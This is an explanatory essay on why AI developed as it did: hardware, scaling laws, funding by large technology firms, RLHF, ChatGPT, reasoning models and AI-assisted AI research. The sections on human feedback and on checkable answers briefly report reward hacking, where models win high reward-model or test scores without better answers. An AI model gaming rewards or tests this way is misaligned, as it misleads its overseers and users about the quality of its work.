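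A general shortage of computing power and labelled data held neural networks back more than the wrong kind of chip did. Hooker uses them as her main example, but she overstates the case when she says they were delayed by decades because CPUs multiplied matrices too badly to train networks with many layers. LeCun's networks were reading cheques in the 1990s, and well-tuned CPU programs were only a few times slower than GPUs at multiplying matrices.

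A clearer example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. According to Hooker, its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs, but performance collapses on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are best suited to large matrix multiplications. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have overtaken the standard design on hardware that suited them, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

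The transformer suited the chips of its day. Vaswani and colleagues gave parallel training as a main motive, and they chose their form of attention over an older one of similar theoretical cost because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. On a fast chip that did one operation at a time, the LSTM would have been at much less of a disadvantage. But the results on longer passages suggest that the transformer was also better at using earlier text, so it does not fully fit Hooker's definition of the hardware lottery.

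Saphra and colleagues point to a physical cause for the winning chip's success, although "lottery" also suggests that it won by chance. In the 2000s, shrinking transistors stopped reducing power use proportionately, so manufacturers designed chips to do more calculations in parallel. Intel added cores to its CPUs for the same reason. If researchers had never used GPUs, almost any other fast chip of 2017 would still have favoured a network that could process many words at once.

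Luck may play a larger part in future, because chip designers now build for transformers. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) worries that this could sideline alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage roughly and refines it in several rounds. Most text diffusion models have used a transformer to do the refining, though, so the risk is greater for designs that make little use of large matrix multiplications. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, which is more than most people will commit to an untested idea.

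### The return of recurrent networks

If recurrent networks can now do as well as transformers, perhaps the transformer was never necessary. Merity (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, saying that the field might have gone another way if researchers had focused on a slightly different result. He trained an LSTM with a single attention calculation on one GPU in his flat for about a day, and it came fairly close to the best results on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text. However, his network was small and still used attention.

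Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) report much larger tests in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, of which 292 were transformers and 380 were built on xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. For any given amount of compute, the best xLSTM had a lower prediction error than the best transformer. They attribute this to xLSTM using less arithmetic to combine information from different words, which leaves more for the rest of the network. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, an xLSTM also produced its first token in 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size.

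Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, helped run the tests, and several of the group work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM. They compared xLSTM with a transformer design from 2023, not with newer ones that activate only part of the network for each token. They measured prediction error rather than performance on tasks. They compared training by the number of operations, while Vaswani and colleagues counted chip time, and a design that needs fewer operations can still take more chip time. The largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4.

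xLSTM models of this kind change the LSTM so that f and i depend only on the current word, not on the previous output. The chip can therefore process a whole passage at once during training. The memory is a matrix that the network fills and reads with keys, values and queries, much as in Schmidhuber's 1991 design. Mamba, another recent rival, also updates its memory in a way that allows parallel training. These designs do without standard attention but keep the parallelism that made the transformer efficient to train.

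*ParaRNN* (2025) comes closer to testing the old design. It keeps each step's dependence on the previous output, but trains in parallel by guessing the results for all positions and then correcting them together over several rounds. With about 400 million parameters, the LSTM variant reached a perplexity of 18.40, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18.40 equally likely tokens. A transformer reached 17.00 and a version of Mamba 16.49. A variant of another older recurrent network had the worst perplexity, 18.56, yet beat the transformer on a test of common-sense sentence completion, 38.7% to 36.1%. Old-style recurrence therefore seems somewhat worse than attention at this size.

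Many developers have settled on hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 models of 2025 include versions with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. Chen and colleagues had found in 2018 that hybrids translated better than either pure transformers or pure recurrent models. A recurrent layer's memory has a fixed size, so it must eventually discard details, while an attention layer can go back to the exact words. Models appear to need much less attention than the original transformer had, but few developers have given it up entirely.

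Even if xLSTM or Mamba perfectly matched the transformer in 2026, that would not show that a substitute existed in 2017. Their developers could copy the surrounding layers, training recipes and filtered web text that others had worked out for transformers, and they wrote their programs for the same GPUs. The success of these models shows that standard attention is not the only route to a good language model. The recurrent and convolutional systems of 2017 to 2019 are better evidence of what would have happened without the Google paper. They were competitive on sentences, several groups were trying to make training parallel, and attention was in wide use, so another group would probably have found something similar within two or three years.

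### A predictable return

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of their transformers fell as a power of the compute C, when they divided it well between the size of the model and the amount of text:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. One petaflop-day gives a loss of 2.66, and ten give 2.66 × 10^(−0.050), or 2.37, which is 11% lower. The typical probability of the right token, e^(−loss), rises from 7.0% to 9.4%. Every further tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by another 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

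Those returns are poor, but they were steady over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of levelling off. A laboratory could train a series of small models, fit a line to the results and estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying for it. The laboratory did not need a new idea either, because the details of the design hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower ones. Four months after the paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

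Other systems also improved predictably with scale. Saphra and colleagues recall a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och showed that translation quality rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the training text, using a model that counted short runs of words. The xLSTM models follow power laws, as transformers do. A laboratory with only LSTMs could have plotted a similar trend in 2020, though probably a less encouraging one, because LSTMs train slowly and struggle with long passages.

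Nobody could derive the scaling law from theory, and parts of it needed correction. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model about five times larger and only twice as much data. They saw that their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, because the data would grow too slowly to support the predicted gains. In 2022 a DeepMind group found that model and data should grow at about the same rate, which removed the reason to expect a contradiction so early. GPT-4 probably used more than twenty times those 10,000 petaflop-days.

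Later researchers also added a constant to the formula, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes, because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local descriptions of the data, because the slope varies between settings. The formula also does not predict what a model with a loss of 2.37 can do that one with a loss of 2.66 cannot. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. A developer could therefore forecast the loss of a model ten times larger fairly well, but had to build it to learn whether anyone would pay to use it.

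## Who paid for ever larger models, and why was the money there?

Large language models had hardly any paying customers in 2020, but companies paid for larger ones anyway, mostly with money they had earned from advertising, software and cloud computing. OpenAI had sold almost nothing by then, and Google used its language models mainly to improve its search engine, which was already very profitable.

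### Profits from advertising and cloud computing

Google had about $48 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2012. A few months later it paid $44 million, less than a thousandth of that, for the company Hinton had formed with his students.

Advertising also gave Google a reason to improve its predictions. It usually charges an advertiser only when somebody clicks, so the expected income from showing an advertisement is the price per click times the chance of a click. An advertisement with a price of $2 per click and a 1% chance of being clicked brings in 2 cents per showing on average, while one with a price of $1 and a 3% chance brings in 3 cents. Over billions of searches, slightly better estimates of these chances are worth a lot of money. Koch and Peterson add that Google and Facebook gave away their services in exchange for personal data, so both had huge stores of data and the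 computers to process it. Google set up the Google Brain research group in 2011, and Facebook hired LeCun to start a laboratory in 2013.

Amazon began renting out computers over the internet in 2006, a business now known as cloud computing. By 2016 the business earned about three quarters of Amazon's operating profit, and Microsoft and Google were building similar ones. A cloud company buys chips and buildings before it knows who will use them. An AI project is less risky for such a company, because it can rent the chips to somebody else if the project fails.

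Universities could not keep up. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* summarises work that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in Science in 2023. They traced the change through several measures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
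| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Most papers still came from universities alone at a time when companies built nearly all the largest models. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index report credited industry with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) notes that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others, so companies also influence what university researchers read and imitate.

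Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's parent company) spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the American government spent over $6 billion. Thompson and Ahmed count government spending more narrowly. They compare the $1.5 billion that American agencies outside the Defense Department allocated to AI research in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on its DeepMind lab in 2019. The DeepMind figure probably covers several years of losses, because it matches a £1.1 billion loan that Alphabet wrote off that year. DeepMind's loss for 2019 alone was £477 million.

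Until about 2023, governments owned enough chips to train the largest models. In 2018 the US Department of Energy opened Summit, a supercomputer with 27,648 GPUs of the type OpenAI later used for GPT-3. At a fifth of their top speed, they could have done GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in just over five days. Frontier, which the department switched on in 2022, could have done GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 in about 80 days on the same assumption. But committees divided the time on these machines among many scientific projects, and few researchers would have dared to ask for a whole machine for months to train one language model. Training such a model on them would have required an official who shared OpenAI's confidence in large models. After about 2023, a government that wanted to train the largest models would also have had to pay for bigger machines.

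### Cheap capital and founder control

The returns on larger models looked modest. François Chollet, who created a widely used AI programming library at Google, told Koch and Peterson that developers had gone from $1 million training runs to $100 million ones for models perhaps twice as good. Investors accept such returns more readily when interest rates are low, as they were for most of the time between late 2008 and early 2022. A billion dollars due in ten years is worth about $820 million today at an interest rate of 2%, but only about $460 million at 8%.

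Low interest rates probably helped young companies with no income find investors. They do not explain the later boom, because the Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5% in 2023 and spending on AI grew fastest after that. The largest companies had little need to borrow in the 2010s anyway.

Founder control had a similar role. Google's founders and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg hold shares with ten votes each, which give them a majority of the votes at their companies although they own a small part of the stock. In October 2022, when Zuckerberg insisted on heavy spending on AI and virtual reality, Meta's shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day, but other shareholders could not overrule him. Amazon and Microsoft, however, have one vote per share. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two companies plan to invest $390 billion this year, more than half the total for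 the four companies. Founders with secure control could make early bets that other managers might have had to defend, but such control was not necessary for spending on today's scale.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, meaning a system that could learn almost any task. Few investors took that aim seriously. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, who had made a fortune from PayPal and Facebook, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to start, and Thiel's fund invested about $2 million. Yudkowsky was already warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's fears, also invested early, as did Elon Musk, who said he did so to keep an eye on AI and not for the returns.

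Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Facebook had also made an offer. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use, and Google agreed, though it never published the board members' names.

The sale alarmed Musk and others. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to him that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. That December they and others, including Sutskever, announced OpenAI as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Donors eventually gave it a little over $130 million.

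That was far too little to compete. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after failing to gain control of it. That December he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its non-profit, that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

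Microsoft had more than $130 billion in cash and securities, so the sum was small by comparison. It also got much of the money back as business, because OpenAI agreed to train its models on Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft gives a customer a $1,000 credit for computing that costs $600 to supply, the credit costs Microsoft only $600, or less if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. By 2023 Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion in all.

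Microsoft's motives are on record because some of its emails became public in an antitrust case against Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told his chief executive that he was very worried about Google's lead. Microsoft's engineers had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, Google's language model, because their computers were inadequate.

### Did people who feared AI start the race?

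People who worried about AI helped to fund or found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They backed DeepMind when few others would. They founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google, and a foundation concerned with AI risk gave it $30 million in 2017. In 2021 several of OpenAI's senior researchers left to found Anthropic, which they wanted to be more careful. Tallinn led its first round of funding, and most of the second came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

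Defenders of these efforts reply that large companies would have entered the field without them. This is convincing for neural networks in general. Google Brain was three years old when Google bought DeepMind, LeCun was already at Facebook, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng in 2014. Scott's email also shows that Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google, which it would have wanted to do even without OpenAI.

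The reply is weaker for very large language models. Google described a model with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, so others were also building larger models. But GPT-3 had 175 billion. Several companies built models at least that large in 2021, after they had seen GPT-3, so their models are not evidence of what they would have done without it. People who feared AI probably caused models of this size to arrive one or two years earlier, and they added at least two strong competitors to a field that Google might otherwise have led at its own pace. Some of them still think this was worthwhile, because the leading laboratories employ more safety researchers than they otherwise would.

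### Learning from human feedback

One line of that safety research became part of the product. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question with three more questions, as some web pages do. OpenAI needed a way to train it to do what users wanted, but nobody could write that goal as a formula.

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a method for this kind of problem. They were interested in safety, since a program that pursues a badly specified goal can do harm. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like the desired behavior. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot had learned to do a backflip.

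With language models the method has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%. When a person prefers B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. In the second stage, the language model writes answers and the program adjusts it to increase

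r − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

where the probabilities are those that the adjusted model and the original one give to the same answer, and β is a small positive number. Suppose an answer scores 3, β is 0.2 and the adjusted model is ten times as likely to write it. The result is 3 − 0.2 × 2.3, or 2.54. Without this penalty, the model tends to find strange texts that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

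OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and published the results in early 2022. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' attempts. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The extra training made existing models much more useful for little money, since even for the largest model it took less than 2% of the compute that GPT-3 had needed.

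Other methods could have produced some of the same improvement. Google had improved its models in 2021 by training them on written instructions with good answers, and its chatbot LaMDA used people's ratings to filter out poor replies. Christiano argued in January 2023 that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, so his research had done little to speed up commercial AI. Google's systems are consistent with that, though he had an obvious interest in the answer. But in OpenAI's own tests, people preferred models trained with feedback to those trained only on examples. A chatbot trained without feedback would probably have been worse, but still good enough to attract users.

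### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it early the next year. According to the New York Times, managers told employees in mid-November to release a chatbot using an older model first, partly because they feared that a rival would release one before they did. The company released ChatGPT for free on 30 November. Employees had bet on its popularity, and the highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week, but it reached a million in five days.

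The new part was a simple window where anybody could type a question and get an answer. The model itself was not a great advance. Programmers had been able to rent similar ones from OpenAI since early 2022.

Several other organisations could have done the same. Google had shown LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in frustration and founded a company that opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by that summer but did not release it, partly to avoid starting a race. Meta put a model for scientific writing online in mid-November and withdrew it after three days because it invented facts. A popular chatbot would therefore probably have appeared by the end of 2023 even if OpenAI had waited.

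Rivals reacted quickly. Google announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023, the day before Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its search engine. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that week when an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a telescope. Anthropic released Claude and Baidu released its own chatbot in March, and Alphabet merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April. Nvidia's sales of data-centre products rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in April to $10.3 billion in the quarter ending in July.

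Total investment responded more slowly. The four largest spenders, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, invested about $150 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023, though they moved money from warehouses and ordinary servers to AI. ChatGPT had given them evidence of demand, but chips were scarce and data centres take years to build. The four companies' spending rose to about $250 billion in 2024.

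### From cryptocurrency to AI

Some of the missing capacity came from people who had built it to make digital money. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum used to pay people whose computers solved puzzles that had no other use, a process called mining. The puzzles required fast memory, so miners bought GPUs. On 15 September 2022, eleven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Ethereum switched to a system in which participants deposited their own coins instead of solving puzzles, and GPU miners immediately lost this income.

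CoreWeave started in 2017 as the cryptocurrency mining company of three commodities traders who, according to Fortune (2024), had first mined as a hobby. They began renting out GPUs when cryptocurrency prices fell. One of the founders, Brian Venturo, told Runtime that an early request came from the makers of a text adventure game who needed chips to run an AI model. Nvidia then became a partner and gave the company access to chips that were hard to get.

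Reports differ on when CoreWeave stopped mining. Cointelegraph's *Former Ethereum miner CoreWeave raises $221M in Series B* puts it long before Ethereum's switch. But The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) cites a company filing in which mining made up 61% of CoreWeave's $15.8 million revenue for 2022, so the company must have mined for a good part of that year.

| Year | Revenue | Data centres at year end | Power in use at year end |
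|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $16 million | 3 | 10 megawatts |
| 2023 | $229 million | 10 | 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | 32 | 360 megawatts |
| 2025 | over $5 billion | 43 | over 850 megawatts |

The last row comes from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. The company had about 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 and 250,000 two years later, so GPUs from the mining era can have made up at most 7% of the later total. Most mining cards also had too little memory, and were connected to one another too slowly, to train large models. CoreWeave mainly brought from mining its experience of running GPUs in bulk and its good relations with Nvidia.

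CoreWeave borrowed money to buy GPUs. It signed a long contract with a customer that promised to pay whether or not it used the chips. Lenders then advanced the money, with the contract and the chips as security. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2023 and 2024, so even this borrowing relied on the profits of an older business.

Bitcoin miners had large sites already connected to the electricity grid, while a new data centre may wait years for a connection. Their chips were no use for AI because they can only mine Bitcoin. In June 2024 CoreWeave agreed to take 200 megawatts from the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific for twelve years. The Block reports that this had grown to 590 megawatts by February 2025, for payments of $10.2 billion over the term. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that only the miners could offer both power and size, and the magazine lists three other mining companies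 that had turned to AI. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion, but the miner's shareholders rejected the deal in October 2025.

Without the miners, AI companies would have waited longer or paid more for some of their power. The delay for the whole industry would probably have been months, because the large cloud companies were building far more capacity themselves.

### A trading fund in Hangzhou

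High-Flyer, an investment fund in Hangzhou, China, used neural networks to predict share prices. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had built a cluster of about 1,100 GPUs by 2020. In 2021 he built a second one with around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for about a billion yuan (some $150 million). The United States banned the sale of these chips to China in October 2022, but the fund kept the ones it had.

In 2023 Liang started DeepSeek, a language model developer, with the fund's money, computers and engineers, so it needed no outside investors. The engineers had also learned to save money. They reported that their second cluster performed nearly as well as Nvidia's own design at about half the cost. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 newer GPUs. The training cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting staff, earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips.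 V3 was the basis for the reasoning model that made the company famous a month later.

Trading profits paid for the cluster, but the purchase was partly a bet on AI. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that he had bought so many GPUs mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do, which suggests that he wanted more than trading required. China would have had strong language models without him, because Alibaba and other large companies were developing their own. But with less pressure from a cheap competitor, they might have published fewer of their methods.

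### Spending in 2026

The four largest spenders invested about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times added up their plans for 2026 and arrived at about $725 billion, 77% more. Fitzgerald tracks the later revisions:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
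| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The October total is slightly below July's because Microsoft cut $5 billion, citing late deliveries from suppliers of data-centre capacity. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter, the four companies invested over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

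Their older businesses can now barely cover this spending. In the first nine months of this year, the four companies earned $498 billion in cash from their operations and invested $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a report on a Turkish finance site. In the same months a year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Fitzgerald puts this year's investment at over $515 billion, probably because he counts equipment on long leases, and by that measure they invested more than they earned. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

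Alphabet is the clearest case. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google's search business brought in $63 billion in the third quarter and that its cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion. Yet Alphabet invested $9.1 billion more than its operations earned. It borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. CoreWeave, which has no search revenue, pays around 8% to 10% interest on several of its loans.

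The largest firms now have AI customers, but they have also begun to depend on outside money. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), the four companies and the software firm Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. Google could cover DeepMind's losses in the 2010s without asking lenders or shareholders, but investment on the scale of that estimate would require both to keep believing that larger models will be profitable.

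## Why has progress been faster since 2024?

Progress may have sped up in 2024 because of a new kind of training that produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Since then, developers have also begun using their own models to do much of the work of building new ones. A surge in investment can hardly explain the speedup, because the largest technology companies invested no more in 2023 than in 2022.

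### How a reasoning model learns

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes. If it has to answer "What is 17 × 24?" immediately, all the work must fit into the few tokens of the answer. If it writes the steps first, it gets another round of calculation with each token, and it can use the results it has already written:

17 × 20 = 340

17 × 4 = 68

340 + 68 = 408

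By 2022 researchers had found that models often gave better answers when prompted to work step by step. Developers also trained models to imitate people's worked solutions, but such solutions are expensive to collect, and imitation favours methods that people have already thought of. Reasoning models learn largely by trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's method. The company started with a version of its V3 model that had only learned to predict text. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a simple program checked whether each one ended in the right answer.

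Suppose that four of 16 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. The training program grades each attempt against the others:

grade = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

A right attempt gets +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. The program adjusts the network so that the tokens in the right attempts become slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. Nobody marks the individual steps, so if an attempt contains the error "17 × 4 = 58" and ends in 398, all its tokens get −0.6, even the correct ones. But over thousands of problems, the kinds of steps that tend to lead to right answers become more common.

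DeepSeek tested the model on the AIME, a contest for strong American school students. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. It also suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often.

The method works only if the model is already fairly good. If all 16 attempts fail, they get equal grades and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 15.6% chance of success, at least one of 16 succeeds 93% of the time. At 1% per attempt, that falls to 15%, and at 0.1%, to under 2%. Years of spending on larger models therefore helped make the new training possible, even if it did not cause progress to speed up.

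This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, then trained the model by trial and error. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the company next trained it on about 800,000 samples, which combined the model's best answers with other material. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

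### More calculation at answer time

Long solutions give a model many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If it repairs half its mistakes, its success rate rises to about 60%. Checking takes extra tokens, and so extra computation, but the network does not have to change.

A developer can also have the model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Doing this with 16 answers per problem raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. The method relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones, so it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

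The Algorithmic Bridge describes two charts that OpenAI published of o1's AIME results. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time OpenAI multiplied the compute by the same factor, whether in training or in answering. Each further gain therefore required more compute than the last, as with larger models. But a user could now pay for a long answer to one hard question instead of waiting for a developer to train a larger model.

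### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's AIME score would place it among the top 500 students in the United States, and that the model ranked in the 89th percentile in programming contests. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning steps, but it did not publish the method and hid the full steps from users.

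DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 the same day and reported similar results in mathematics. Both companies published their methods, which were simpler than many outsiders had expected. Neither method needed a separate program to search through possible next steps.

Both companies knew about o1 and responded quickly, which suggests imitation. o1 showed that this kind of training worked and was worth the compute. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on text from its models, which might have helped with the finished R1. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps, which limited what anyone could copy, and R1-Zero's AIME score rose through trial and error on problems with known answers.

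Most of the ingredients of o1 were already public. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own written steps when they led to the right answer. DeepSeek published the rule for grading its 16 attempts in February 2024, seven months before o1. That July, Google DeepMind announced a system that had learned by trial and error to write mathematical proofs a computer could check. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with the reinforcement learning behind the Go program AlphaGo a "holy grail" for many laboratories.

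Reasoning models were therefore a common next step, and OpenAI took it first. R1 and Kimi k1.5 were not fully independent discoveries, because o1 had already shown which direction to pursue. But DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have worked out their recipes separately, so the method probably did not depend on a secret known only to OpenAI.

### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics suits this training because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is rarely right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a quarter of random guesses would earn a reward, and the training would reinforce the reasoning that came before them even when it was wrong.

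For programming contest problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against prepared tests. Ordinary software often comes with tests too, which are short programs that check whether the main program works correctly, and many public projects on GitHub include them. An AI developer can take a version of a project from before a bug was fixed, ask a model to fix the bug, and run the tests. Programmers wrote these tests to protect their own software, but they became a free source of rewards, much as Reddit's votes had become a free filter for text.

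No such check exists for an essay or a business plan. DeepSeek used reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because with more training the model learned to get high scores without giving better answers. A program can also pass code tests without doing what its user wanted, but the tests are harder to exploit than reward models. So the gains since 2024 have been largest in work that a computer can check, which includes a good deal of AI research.

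### Does AI now speed up AI research?

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company accepted in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work for the second.

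Research does not necessarily speed up as much as code output. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, the same project takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic's engineers now each add about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In July, METR (2026) calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce that increase, under different assumptions. If coding and other work cannot easily replace each other, AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast. Researchers would then spend about a third as long on it and get 2.75 times as much done overall. If coding can replace nearly all other work, it need only have become 4.2 times as fast, because researchers would now spend almost twice as long on it.

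Surveys that ask only about speed can overstate AI's benefit, because people also use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were hardly worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked about value as well as speed when it surveyed technical workers in May. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company equally.

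Anthropic's public estimates of the overall effect were much lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company acknowledged in an August report that AI had sped up its work considerably, but put the gain at less than double. In September it still found no sustained doubling. But the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

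METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

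The guess of 80% is hard to test, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a road map. The estimated speed-up also depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 times instead of 1.9 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

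*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's help with research could keep progress accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and computers if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) made AI research at least 15% more productive.

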